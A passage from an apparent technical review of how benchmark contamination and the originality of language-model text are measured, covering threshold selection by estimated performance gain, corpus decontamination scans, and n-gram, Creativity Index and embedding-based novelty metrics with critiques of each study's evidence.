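Singh and colleagues also searched the Pile and found substantial contamination in HumanEval and HellaSwag, where Xu and colleagues found no dirty items. The different thresholds probably explain much of the difference. For HumanEval, Singh and colleagues counted an item as contaminated when its longest match covered roughly a tenth of its tokens, whereas Xu and colleagues required 80% of its strings to match.

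A threshold of a tenth sounds arbitrary, but Singh and colleagues chose it by a procedure they call ConTAM, the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method. Nobody has a list of the items that a model was unfairly prepared for, so they judge a rule by whether the model does better on the items it flags. Their measure is the estimated performance gain (EPG):

EPG = score on the whole test − score on the clean items

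Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. A rule flags 400 of the 1,000 questions, and the model gets 360 of the other 600 right. The EPG is 70% − 60%, or 10 points. If the rule had flagged 400 questions at random, the model would have scored about 70% on the rest, and the EPG would have been close to zero.

Lowering the threshold moves more items into the contaminated set. The EPG rises if the model does better on those items than on the ones that stay clean, and it falls if they are false alarms. A very small clean set can produce a large EPG by chance, so Singh and colleagues divide the EPG by its standard error and choose the threshold with the highest result:

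*z* = EPG / (*σ* / √*N*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole test and *N* is the number of clean items. In the example, *σ* is 0.46 and *N* is 600, so *z* is about 5.3.

Singh and colleagues applied the method to 13 tests and seven models, four from Meta's Llama 1 family and three from the Pythia family. They searched each family's pretraining data for matching runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. The best threshold varied by test, from about 5% of an item's tokens on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, to 40% on Natural Questions, which contains factual questions.

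### Why longer n-grams miss items that matter

For nearly every test, Singh and colleagues got the best results with *n* = 8, the smallest value they tried. Their main example is the largest Llama 1 model's performance on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects. With *n* = 8, 67.9% of the items had at least one match, compared with only 33.8% with *n* = 10. The model did unusually well on the items that matched only at *n* = 8, so classing them as clean at *n* = 10 shrank the EPG. Requiring an n-gram to occur more than once in the training data had a similar effect.

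Long n-grams can miss near-copies because a small change breaks the match. One GSM8K question asks about the wheels on "57 cars and 73 motorcycles". The closest text in Llama 1's training data has "cars and 73 motorcycles" with a different number of cars. The two larger Llama 1 models answered the question correctly and the two smaller ones did not, which is consistent with the larger models having learned something from the near-copy. Singh and colleagues stress that a single item isn't enough to establish this.

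PIQA is a questionable example, however. On this test, the candidate answer to which a model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice, so a common phrase in the correct answer can raise the score even if the model was never trained on anything like the question. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility and doubt that all such matches should count as contamination. The similar pattern they found across most of the other tests is stronger evidence for *n* = 8.

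Scoring each item by its longest match alone revealed a significant EPG for 54 of the 91 combinations of model and test, compared with 33 to 37 for the scores that add up all matches. It was also the only score that detected any effect on GSM8K, MBPP and MATH, a set of competition problems. Allowing a few mismatched tokens within a match made almost no difference, because it barely changed the ranking of items from most to least contaminated.

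With the best rule for each test, the estimated gains were large. The largest Llama 1 model had an EPG of 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 on HumanEval. Developers had usually reported that contamination made little difference to their models' scores, or even seemed to lower them. Singh and colleagues conclude that many of these developers used rules that were too strict or too loose to detect the effect.

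These gains are correlations. A question that shares wording with the web may be easier for reasons unrelated to memory, such as a familiar topic, and Singh and colleagues did not test this by retraining a model without the matching documents. Picking the threshold with the highest *z* also favours large estimates. The gains suggest that the effect can be much bigger than developers had reported, but its exact size is uncertain.

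### False positives

The opposite error is to flag items that gave the model no advantage. Under the most lenient settings, up to about 90% of the items in GSM8K, MATH or MBPP shared some text with the training data, yet the Pythia models showed no significant gain on any of the three. The models may have been too weak to benefit from real copies, but many of the matches were plainly stock phrases. For example, the seven-word phrase "to make every square inch of the" can occur in many texts unrelated to a GSM8K question. Adding up several such phrases from unrelated documents can give an original question a high score, so it helps to count only the longest match.

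Short questions cause a similar problem. Xu and colleagues found the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" in a web page that lists unrelated sentences. Such accidental matches made up only 1% to 3% of their dirty items because the threshold was high. Quoted passages are harder to classify. A famous speech or an encyclopedia paragraph may appear in thousands of documents, and a test that quotes it will match all of them even if its questions are new.

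How much a false positive matters depends on whether the developer removes training documents or test items. Deleting a few harmless documents from a corpus of trillions of tokens has almost no effect, but dropping harmless items from a test makes the clean subset smaller and can make it unrepresentative.

### Decontamination in 2026

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a scan that addresses each of these sources of error. The team used it to clean the training data for six open-data models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, four of which trained on 22 trillion tokens each. The team indexed the 8-grams of the test items, which is a far smaller job than indexing the corpus, and checked every training document against that index. When an 8-gram matches, the software extends the match token by token and scores the overlap. Rare n-grams count for more than common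 ones, which reduces the weight of stock phrases, and short items have to match more closely than long ones. The software also treats the question, the answer and any quoted passage separately, so a copied question counts for less when its answer is missing. The team removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

The scan covered 208 tests, but the team removed documents only for the 18 tests on which it reports results. In the datasets it had finished cleaning, it found 197,149 matches between documents and test items and deleted 88,625 documents. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 85% of the matches. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, had none. Most matches were close to exact, with scores of at least 0.95.

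Even in the worst-affected dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched. Other studies report much higher rates because they measure the share of test items rather than training documents, and a tiny fraction of a huge corpus can contain a large part of a test. Anyone who evaluates these models on a test outside the 18 should run a new check, because documents matching that test may still be in the training data. The team warns that its scan won't find paraphrased or translated items, which matters because the corpus includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

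Smaller projects can make the more basic mistake of leaving a data source out of the check. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. They found that 175 of the 450 items in their logic test (39%) shared a 13-gram with the training data, while their mathematics and everyday-reasoning tests had no overlap. The logic items and some of the training examples came from the same collection of puzzles, which the original check had skipped because the team assumed it was used only for testing.

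Removing the 175 items changed models' scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 points. Changes this uneven can alter which model scores higher, whereas contamination that raised every score equally would leave comparisons between models valid. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret the uneven changes as a sign that some models had memorized more than others. This is plausible, but the removed puzzles may also have differed in difficulty from the remaining ones.

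### From a clean check to a claim about generalization

Researchers often cite low n-gram overlap between training and test questions to argue that a model's improvement is genuine. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on 9,225 difficult mathematics and science problems written by GPT-5, with solutions from a larger model. The Qwen3 model's score rose from 65.8% to 70.1% on GPQA Diamond and from 7.3% to 9.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. To rule out contamination, the researchers compared each training question with every test question, dividing the number of n-grams the two share by the number of distinct n-grams in either. They then averaged the highest value for each training question.

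The average for GPQA Diamond was zero with both 8-grams and 13-grams. For Humanity's Last Exam, it was 0.0000079 with 8-grams and zero with 13-grams. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the gains are "unlikely to come from contamination".

Even one exact copy among the 9,225 questions would have raised the average by about 0.00011, which is 14 times the value for Humanity's Last Exam. A short test question quoted inside a long training question would raise it much less, but the 13-gram result rules this out for test questions of 13 words or more. The training questions therefore contain no verbatim copies of questions from either test, except possibly ones shorter than 13 words.

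This check is not enough to support the conclusion about the gains. It left out the solutions, which make up nearly all of the new training text, averaging 11,000 words compared with 211 for the questions. It also covered only two of the paper's seven tests, and the biggest improvement was on one of the others, the November 2025 round of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. GPT-5 may also have been trained on the test questions and produced reworded versions of them, which no n-gram check would detect.

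For the tournament, dates are better evidence than n-gram matches. The problems and solutions came from model versions dated July and August 2025, so those models could not have trained on the November questions. The small model still improved from 57.3% to 67.0% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 1.5 to 18.9 points). The dates rule out reworded copies of the new questions as well as exact ones, though the training data could still include older problems solved the same way.

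A clean result shows only that the searched text contains no run of *n* or more tokens from the test items, or that no item's overlap with that text exceeds the threshold. If the search covered the whole training corpus, verbatim memorization of whole test items is unlikely to explain the score. This check is useful because exact copies are common on the web and easy to remove. But it doesn't show whether the model solved the questions by a method that would also work on unfamiliar ones.

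The Greek project's mathematics test had no 13-gram overlap with the training data, but its scores could still mislead. To enlarge the test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a commercial language model translate GSM8K questions into Greek. A model from the same family had written much of the Greek reasoning in their training data. On 250 questions translated by people, the original Qwen model scored 95.6% and a version trained on the Greek reasoning scored 93.6%. On the machine-translated questions, the original model scored 90.7% and the trained version 95.3%. The two sets contain different questions, but a difference in difficulty would not normally lower one model's score and raise the other's. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the reversal to style, because the trained version, unlike the original, had learned from Greek similar to the translator's.

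An overlap check can't show that a model generalizes, so that claim needs other evidence. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents 13,565 generated practice tasks for models that operate a computer through its command line, and reports no 13-gram overlap between the task descriptions and Terminal-Bench, its main test. The practice tasks were still meant to prepare models for that kind of test, since the paper criticizes earlier datasets for covering too little of what Terminal-Bench contains. To support its claim that the training improves general abilities, the paper relies on results from other kinds of tasks and from different software for connecting the model to the command line.

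## Whether unseen wording is original writing

Researchers also use n-gram searches to assess whether a model's writing is original. But a string of random words has an n-novelty close to 1, so a high score isn't enough on its own to show originality. Some researchers have tried to improve the measure by counting overlap differently, and others by adding a score for quality. Others have tested n-gram novelty against the judgment of professional writers.

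### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measured how much of a text someone could rebuild from pieces of existing web pages. They first choose a minimum length *L* and mark every word that lies inside a run of at least *L* words found in the reference corpus. The share of words left unmarked is the text's *L*-uniqueness. The Creativity Index adds up this share for every *L* from 5 to 12:

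Creativity Index = uniq(5) + uniq(6) + … + uniq(12)

The sum covers only lengths 5 to 12 because almost every word is marked at shorter lengths and almost none at longer ones. The index therefore ranges from 0 to 8. Suppose a text has 20 words, with a run of nine that occurs on one web page and a separate run of eight that occurs on another.

| Minimum length *L* | Words outside any match | *L*-uniqueness |
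|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | 3 of 20 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 11 of 20 | 0.55 |
| 10 to 12 | 20 of 20 | 1 |

The index is 4 × 0.15 + 0.55 + 3 × 1 = 4.15. The same text looks more original by n-novelty, because 7 of its 16 5-grams (44%) are new, while only 15% of its words are unique at *L* = 5. An n-gram that crosses the edge of a copied run counts as new even if most of its words are copied. Text pieced together from borrowed phrases therefore scores as more original on n-novelty than on the Creativity Index.

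Lu and colleagues find the matches with an algorithm they call DJ Search, which keeps one pointer at the start of a run and another at its end. It first checks whether the corpus contains words 1 to 5. If so, the end pointer moves forward and the algorithm checks words 1 to 6, and so on. If words 1 to 9 are in the corpus but words 1 to 10 are not, the start pointer moves forward and the next lookup is for words 2 to 10. The algorithm can skip the shorter runs that start at word 2 because they lie inside a run it has already found. Neither pointer moves back, so a 256-word text needs at most about 500 lookups, compared with about 32,000 for checking every run separately.

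A second version of the index also accepts near-verbatim matches. For each content word in one run, the software finds the word in the other run with the closest embedding, and it averages these distances. It then repeats the calculation in the other direction and keeps the larger average. This is a variant of Word Mover's Distance. The software can compute the distance between any two words in advance, so the method takes much less computation than embedding every run. To save more time, it looks for near-matches only when it finds no exact match, and only in the documents whose vocabulary best fits the text. But the distance ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" count as identical.

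### How human writers compared with the models of 2022 to 2024

Lu and colleagues had five models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat, continue novels, poems and speeches from their opening sentences. They compared the results with 100 human texts of each kind, checking both against a reference corpus of 900 million web documents. When only verbatim matches were counted, the human texts had a Creativity Index 52% higher than the models' for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold or creative made no statistically significant difference.

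Counting near-verbatim matches widened the gap for novels to 103%, so some of the wording that had looked new in the models' texts was close to existing phrases. The models' matches also came from fewer sources. Lu and colleagues found that the 50 most useful documents for each text left 33% of the words unmatched in the models' texts, compared with 57% in the human ones.

The result for novels is the most reliable of the three. The human novels appeared after the reference corpus was collected, but the poems and speeches were already on the web and would have scored close to zero, so Lu and colleagues removed documents that copied, quoted or cited each human text before scoring it. This also removed pages on the same subject, which are the most likely to share ordinary phrases with the text. The models' texts did not benefit from this filtering, so the gap for speeches is probably too large.

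The comparison with GPT-4 is harder to interpret. Much of GPT-4's training data was newer than the reference corpus or private, so Lu and colleagues replaced the corpus with text written by three other models. Human novels scored 30% higher than GPT-4's. This shows that GPT-4's writing resembled the other models' text more than human writing did, which is unsurprising. It is weak evidence of how much GPT-4 took from its own training data.

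All of these models are now old, so the figures don't show how people compare with current systems. The index also has the same basic limitation as n-novelty, since nonsense would score close to the maximum of 8.

### Combining originality with quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, require an output to be good as well as new. They measure originality as n-novelty relative to the model's training data, and they have GPT-4o rate the output's quality from 1 to 5, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. Their novelty score is the harmonic mean of the two:

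novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

Unlike an ordinary average, the harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. One of the paper's examples is a request for a line of poetry about "ray" that ends in "sea". The response, "A trembling ray of light that crosses the sea", scored 4 out of 5, which is 0.75 if the 1-to-5 scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. The line has five 5-grams. If three of them were unseen, its originality would be 0.6 and its novelty would be 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 0.67.

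Another request was for a line that rhymes with "remain", and the response was "Not proof enough such object". It earned 1 point, so its quality is 0. Even if its single 5-gram is unseen, making its originality 1, its novelty is 0. An ordinary average of originality and quality would have been 0.5.

GPT-4o assigns the quality score based on relevance, coherence, grammar and following the instructions, so a competent but dull line can get full marks. Its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.53 to 0.62, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 between two human raters.

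Padmakumar and colleagues tested Pythia and OLMo models on 250 prompts for each of three tasks. The models had to continue a children's story, write a line of poetry following an instruction, or solve a practical problem with a limited set of household objects. They used the reference answers supplied with each dataset as the baseline. The table gives originality, quality and novelty for 5-grams.

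| Task | Reference answers | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.36 / 0.88 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.77 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.85 / 0.55 |
| Poetry | 0.36 / 0.63 / 0.36 | 0.41 / 0.39 / 0.26 | 0.71 / 0.62 / 0.59 |
| Household objects | 0.60 / 0.91 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 0.62 / 0.56 |

Padmakumar and colleagues calculate the harmonic mean for each output and then average the results, so the third number in a cell can differ from the harmonic mean of the first two. For OLMo-7B's poetry, novelty is 0.26 rather than the 0.40 that the two averages would give, because the original lines were often not the good ones.

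OLMo-7B scored below the reference texts on all three tasks, mainly because its quality was lower. Its wording was slightly more original than theirs on stories and poetry. Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones, mostly because their quality was better. Post-training raised both originality and quality, although Lu and colleagues had found that it lowered the Creativity Index.

Padmakumar and colleagues concluded that model text is less novel than human text, but two of their three baselines are poor evidence for this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories, so the story task has no human baseline. The reference poetry comes from poetry websites and Reddit, and some of it may well be in the training data. Only 46% of the reference poetry's 6-grams were new relative to OLMo's pretraining data, compared with 57% for OLMo-7B's lines. Merrill and colleagues had the same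 problem with held-out text from the Pile. Such overlap with the training data could explain much of the post-trained model's lead on poetry. The paper's final version, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, makes the narrower claim that text from some models without post-training is less novel than human text from the internet.

### The trade-off between originality and quality

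Padmakumar and colleagues also varied OLMo-7B's temperature, with these results for stories and 5-grams.

| Temperature | Originality | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

As temperature increases, originality keeps rising, while novelty rises and then falls as the stories stop making sense. The paper calls the novelty curve U-shaped, but it is an inverted U. The best temperature was about 1.5 for poetry and between 0.75 and 1 for the household problems, so no single setting suits every task. Anyone who looked only at the share of unseen n-grams would have chosen a temperature of 2 each time.

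Prompting had similar drawbacks. In one method, the post-trained model answered the same request several times without being allowed to reuse concepts from its earlier answers. For stories, this raised the share of unseen 6-grams from 68% to 73% but lowered quality from 0.85 to 0.74. On the household problems, both this method and a direct request for novelty lowered the novelty score. Showing OLMo-7B examples with high novelty scores worked a little better, and on poetry and the household problems it improved both originality and quality. All these gains were small compared with those from post-training.

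### What professional writers judged creative

A model assigned the quality score in these experiments. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead had 26 professional writers read passages closely and rate individual expressions. Fifty passages of about 400 words came from fiction in the *New Yorker*. OLMo (7 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (32 billion) generated 25 passages each from one-sentence summaries of the human passages. A smaller follow-up added five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025.

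For each highlighted expression, the writers said whether it made sense by itself, whether it made sense in context and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if all three answers were yes. The study collected 8,618 of these annotations, covering 2,783 different expressions. The writers could also highlight creative expressions that the software had not selected.

Saakyan and colleagues measured n-gram novelty as perplexity under an infini-gram model, which has no fixed *n*. For each word, the model finds the longest run of words immediately before it that occurs in the training corpus, then calculates how often the word follows that run. If the four words of an expression have probabilities of 1/2, 1/10, 1/4 and 1/5, their product is 1/400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, or about 4.5. Higher perplexity means the wording is less predictable from the corpus.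 Because the measure is graded, it can distinguish between two expressions that are both absent from the corpus.

Writers were more likely to judge an expression creative if it had higher perplexity. Each increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity multiplied the odds by 1.96. In the fitted model, the probability that an average writer judges a human-written expression creative is 3.6% at average perplexity and 6.8% one standard deviation higher.

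That relationship is clear, but it is a weak basis for classifying any particular expression. About 91% of the ratings for expressions in the top quarter by perplexity were not "creative", and 79% of the distinct expressions in that quarter received no "creative" rating from any writer. Conversely, about 25% of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, and 8% were in the bottom quarter.

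The line "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human passage, uses ordinary words, but a writer praised it for conveying a narrator's emotional distance from his partner. By contrast, GPT-5's description of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was highly novel by perplexity, but a writer found that it did not make sense in context.

The 91% figure is high partly because creative expressions are rare in any prose. The writers marked only 7% of the preselected expressions as novel, so even a perfect measure that ranked all of these first would leave 72% of its top quarter unmarked. The 25% figure is partly a result of how perplexity is calculated. Perplexity averages over all the words in an expression, so a stock phrase can lower the score of an expression that also contains a surprising one. "The days of the week whisk by like panties" was among the creative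 expressions with low perplexity, probably because "the days of the week" is so predictable.

The writers also disagreed about which expressions were novel. Saakyan and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.78 for novelty, where 1 is perfect, but this score is calculated as if a guessing rater were equally likely to answer yes or no. Two raters who each marked a random 7% of expressions would agree on 87% of them and score 0.74. The writers therefore agreed only a little more than chance, and no measure could have matched all of them.

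The odds ratio may also be biased. The software highlighted expressions partly because they contained unseen n-grams, and it prompted the writers about each one. Writers had to point out any other creative expressions themselves, and the analysis counted any expression they didn't mention as not creative. This probably made the link between creativity and n-gram novelty look stronger than it is.

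### Where human and model writing differed

Expressions from all four models were less likely to be creative than expressions from the *New Yorker* passages.

| Model | Odds of being creative, relative to human text | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.68 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.59 | 0.44 to 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.94 |

The human baseline is fiction from a highly selective magazine, so the gap between the models' writing and ordinary human writing may be smaller. The estimates for GPT-5 and Claude are also imprecise because each is based on five passages.

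In the OLMo models' text, expressions with more novel wording (higher perplexity) were less likely to make sense in context, while perplexity had no detectable effect in the human text. For OLMo-2, each standard deviation increase in perplexity cut the odds of making sense by about 38%. For the older OLMo, the drop was about 16%, which is not clearly different from the human result. GPT-5 and Claude showed the same tendency, but the effect was not statistically significant, and Saakyan and colleagues could not search those models' training data.

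At average perplexity, OLMo-2's expressions made sense in context more often than the human ones. According to the fitted model, they fell behind only when perplexity was more than about 0.9 standard deviations above average. If a person and a model produce the same share of unseen wording, more of the model's share may consist of phrases that don't make sense in context, so comparing them on n-novelty alone can overstate the model's originality.

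N-novelty is therefore better for comparing large collections of text than for identifying original sentences, and even large comparisons need a separate check on quality. Optimizing a model for n-novelty would be even riskier, because the easiest way to raise the score is to write strangely.

### Whether a model can judge novelty better

Saakyan and colleagues also tested five language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as judges. They gave the models the same passages and asked them to pick out the expressions that the writers had marked as novel. They scored the answers with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of a model's picks that were right and the share of the writers' picks that it found. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-5 scored 41 out of 100, compared with 10 for random selection. At finding expressions that did not make sense in context, it scored 14, compared with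 2 for random selection. A perfect score was out of reach because the writers disagreed so much. Even so, a judge this weak at finding such expressions could reward the strange wording that inflates n-novelty.

The team then compared GPT-5's judgments with the Creativity Index on pairs of imitations of famous authors. A trained writer wrote one version in each pair and a model wrote the other, and three experts chose the version they preferred. A one-standard-deviation advantage in the Creativity Index multiplied the odds of being preferred by 1.66, and the same advantage in GPT-5's count of novel expressions multiplied them by 1.88. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that the model judge aligns better with expert preferences, but the evidence is thin because adding GPT-5's count to a statistical model that already included the Creativity Index did not significantly improve the fit (*p* = 0.096).

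Every pair also contained one human text and one machine text. If the experts usually preferred the human version, any score that distinguishes the two would predict their choices, whether or not it measures novelty. Lu and colleagues had already shown that the Creativity Index is good at detecting machine text. In a separate set of pairs, models wrote both versions and members of the public chose between them. Their choices were more weakly related to GPT-5's count (an odds ratio of 1.24, *p* = 0.054).

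None of these tests shows whether a judge can recognize copying. The writers rated how novel an expression seemed, so they could mistake a line copied from an obscure book for a new one. A model judge that agreed perfectly with them would make the same mistakes. Even if the book was in its training data, the judge may not recognize the line or report it. Testing this would require mixing copied lines with new ones and checking which the judge called novel.

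Padmakumar and colleagues use GPT-4o only to judge quality. They assess originality with a corpus search, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's memory. This makes sense for open-data models, and the search would catch the line from the obscure book if the book is in the corpus. But as they acknowledge, a close paraphrase of a training text can still pass as original.

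## Measuring distance to the nearest training example

A close paraphrase can pass any search for exact wording, so Davydov and colleagues compare meanings instead. They define the novelty of a model's output as its cosine distance from the closest item in the training corpus:

novelty(*y*) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*)) over all items *d* in the corpus

Here *y* is the output and φ is the embedding model. If a corpus holds three items whose cosine similarities to an output are 0.30, 0.62 and 0.91, the output's novelty is 1 − 0.91 = 0.09. The first two items don't affect the score, because one close item is enough to make an output unoriginal.

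### From a corpus to a score

Comparing every output with every passage in a corpus of trillions of tokens would take too long, so the method narrows the search in stages:

1. Cut the corpus into chunks of 512 tokens. Each chunk shares 50 tokens with the next, so that a sentence at a boundary is less likely to lose its context.
2. Compute an embedding for every chunk and store the embeddings in a searchable index.
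3. For each output, retrieve the 100 chunks with the highest cosine similarity.
4. Cut the output and its 100 candidates into pieces of *k* tokens. A second model, ColBERTv2, scores each piece of the output against the candidates, and the highest score counts. Repeat this for ten values of *k*, from 50 to 500.
5. Score human-written texts in the same way, and divide each of the model's scores by the median human score for that *k*.
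6. Report the median of these ratios.

A ratio above 1 means the output is closer to the corpus than typical human writing is. Cosine similarity only selects the candidates. ColBERTv2, which compares texts token by token, then scores them on a different scale, so the final number is not the cosine distance in the definition.

Embedding the training data of two small model families took about 8,000 hours on high-end processors, and the embeddings and indexes fill about 20 TB. Later searches take much less computing time. Scoring every model's answers to one benchmark took about an hour and a half on the same kind of processor, plus 30 hours on ordinary ones.

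### Results for SmolLM

Davydov and colleagues tested eight models from the SmolLM and SmolLM2 families. They used the 360-million-parameter and 1.7-billion-parameter models from each family, with and without instruction tuning, which is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

For open-ended writing, the human baseline was 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers. When given the first 1,000 tokens of these texts to continue, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Both families scored higher with no text to continue, which means their writing was closer to the corpus. This may be due more to subject matter than to copying. A continuation takes its subject from a document that is supposed to be new, while a model that chooses its own subject tends to pick one that the corpus covers well.

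The baseline texts may not all be new, either. Davydov and colleagues treat them as absent from the training data because they come from a collection that was not one of the training sources. But a Reddit post or a paper can also enter a corpus through a general web crawl. Any such overlap would make the models look more novel by comparison, as it did with held-out text from the Pile.

Without a prompt, the models' scores generally fell as the pieces got longer, but even at 500 tokens they differed significantly from the human scores. Davydov and colleagues conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had reported. That conclusion is too strong, because their scores measure similarity in meaning rather than the exact word overlap that n-gram studies count. Two 500-token recipes for the same bread can be very similar in meaning even if neither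 writer has seen the other's recipe.

The researchers also scored answers to three benchmarks, keeping only those that met a standard of correctness. Scores were highest on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and lower on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and on a rewriting task. The researchers attribute the high GSM8K scores to the small number of ways to write out a correct solution. But this should make human solutions similar to the corpus too, so dividing by the human score should cancel most of the effect. The rewriting task's reference answers were written by a language model, so its baseline was the Reddit posts and papers instead. Comparisons between tasks are therefore hard to interpret.

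The smaller SmolLM2 models produced more novel outputs than the larger ones in five of six comparisons on these benchmarks. Davydov and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more. In unprompted writing, however, the smaller model without instruction tuning produced text closer to the corpus than the larger one did. The correctness filter could also have affected the benchmark results. Before instruction tuning, the small model solved 40 of the mathematics problems and the large one 394, so the comparison partly reflects which problems each could solve.

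Instruction tuning made SmolLM2's answers more novel on all three benchmarks, at both sizes. In the older SmolLM family, the effect was clear only on TruthfulQA.

### What a score of 4.88 means

The paper illustrates the effect of instruction tuning with the question of what happens if you swallow gum. Without instruction tuning, the larger SmolLM2 model answered "Swallowing gum is not harmful" and scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned version warned that gum can block the digestive system and scored 0.51.

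The size of these ratios depends on the scale, so a ratio of 4.88 does not mean the first answer is 4.88 times as similar to the corpus as a typical human answer. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that the raw scores are non-linear, and the paper does not explain where their zero point lies. Suppose the median human answer scores 10 and two model answers score 12 and 8, giving ratios of 1.2 and 0.8. If the scale started 7 points higher, the same three answers would score 3, 5 and 1. Their order would stay the same, but the ratios would be 1.67 and 0.33. If the raw scores could not exceed 1, a ratio of 4.88 would require a median human score of 0.205 or less, so a small denominator would explain much of the high ratio.

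Length is another problem. Dividing by the score of human pieces of the same length works only when the texts are long enough to cut. The shorter gum answer has about ten tokens and the longer one perhaps forty, so both are shorter than the smallest piece. At that length, changing *k* changes only the training passages, and the calibration doesn't correct for the difference in length between the answers. The paper's other high-scoring TruthfulQA example, "I have no comment," scores 4.18 and is also very short. Both short answers begin with "A:", a common format for questions and answers on the web. The high scores may partly reflect brevity and format.

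A mathematics example suggests that the score may not depend only on meaning. The problem is to find how long a car takes to travel 480 miles at half of 60 miles per hour. Both versions of the model divided 60 by 2, then 480 by 30, in nearly the same words, but one solution scored 1.31 and the other 0.73. These scores fall on opposite sides of the human median, so differences between single answers mean little.

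The gum answers also contradict each other, since one says swallowing gum is harmless and the other says it can cause a blockage. The benchmark's reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system. The filter accepted both contradictory answers, so an answer can still score as novel because it is wrong or misleading.

To compare the scores with human judgment, one person read 149 pairs of TruthfulQA answers, without knowing which model had written them, and chose the more novel or creative answer in each pair. These choices agreed with the metric in 83% of the pairs. But people may find longer, more detailed answers more creative, and the reader could not know what was in the corpus.

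The ranking of whole groups of answers is more reliable than individual ratios. When Davydov and colleagues replaced the TruthfulQA baseline with a second set of approved answers, the ratios changed and the two instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models swapped places. Both models' answers still scored as more novel than those from the versions without instruction tuning. Davydov and colleagues warn against using the scores to identify memorized text or settle copyright questions.

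### Whether the search finds the nearest passage

A search that misses the nearest passage makes an output look more novel than it is. Davydov and colleagues checked whether 100 candidates were enough by looking at the retrieval rank of the candidate ColBERTv2 scored highest. That candidate was usually among the first 20 retrieved and rarely ranked between 90th and 100th.

This is reassuring for whole outputs but not for short pieces. The check used pieces of 500 tokens, and the search retrieves candidates only once, for the whole output. Suppose one paragraph of a long story about sailing paraphrases a web page on tax law. The 100 candidates will mostly be about sailing. If the tax page isn't among them, cutting the story into 50-token pieces afterwards and comparing those with the candidates won't find it.

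To measure the search's bias towards information near the beginning of a passage, the team took a sentence from the middle of each of 9,518 documents and moved the chunk boundaries to change the sentence's position within its chunk. The chunk containing the sentence usually ranked first, and even when the sentence was at the end of its chunk, the average rank worsened by only about one place. But that chunk competed only with others from the same document, which had 4 to 14 chunks. In an index of a whole corpus, a small loss of similarity could drop the right chunk below many more competitors. The queries were also exact sentences from the documents, so the test doesn't measure how well the search finds paraphrases.

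### Three findings on post-training

The instruction-tuning result has a more basic problem. The paper's list of embedded datasets contains only pretraining data, so anything a model learned from instruction-tuning examples can score as novel. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction-tuned model was asked how many people are in its family, and it apologized that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. This stock reply scored 0.52, almost the same as the gum warning, although Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning had explicitly taught this behaviour.

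Two other teams have compared models before and after post-training, and their results conflict.

| Study | Models | Text searched | Measure | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo | Web pages, without post-training data | Creativity Index | 30.1% less original |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | OLMo-7B | Pretraining and post-training data | Share of unseen 4-, 5- and 6-grams | More original on all three tasks |
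| Davydov and colleagues | SmolLM and SmolLM2 | Pretraining data only | Similarity to the nearest passage | SmolLM2 more original on all three tasks |

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Lu and colleagues because they searched the model's own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection. The lack of post-training data in the web collection can't explain the difference. Leaving that data out hides matches and makes post-trained models look more original, yet Lu and colleagues found them less original, so adding it could only have made the drop larger. A web collection could make post-trained models look less original if it contains phrases that they use but that are not in their training data. But OLMo's training data also consists largely of web pages, so it is hard to see why this would reverse the result.

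Changing the metric can reverse which of two texts ranks as more novel, even on the same corpus. Suppose two texts have 20 words each. Text A contains a 12-word run that occurs on one web page. In text B, every 5-gram in the first 13 words occurs on some page, but no 6-gram does.

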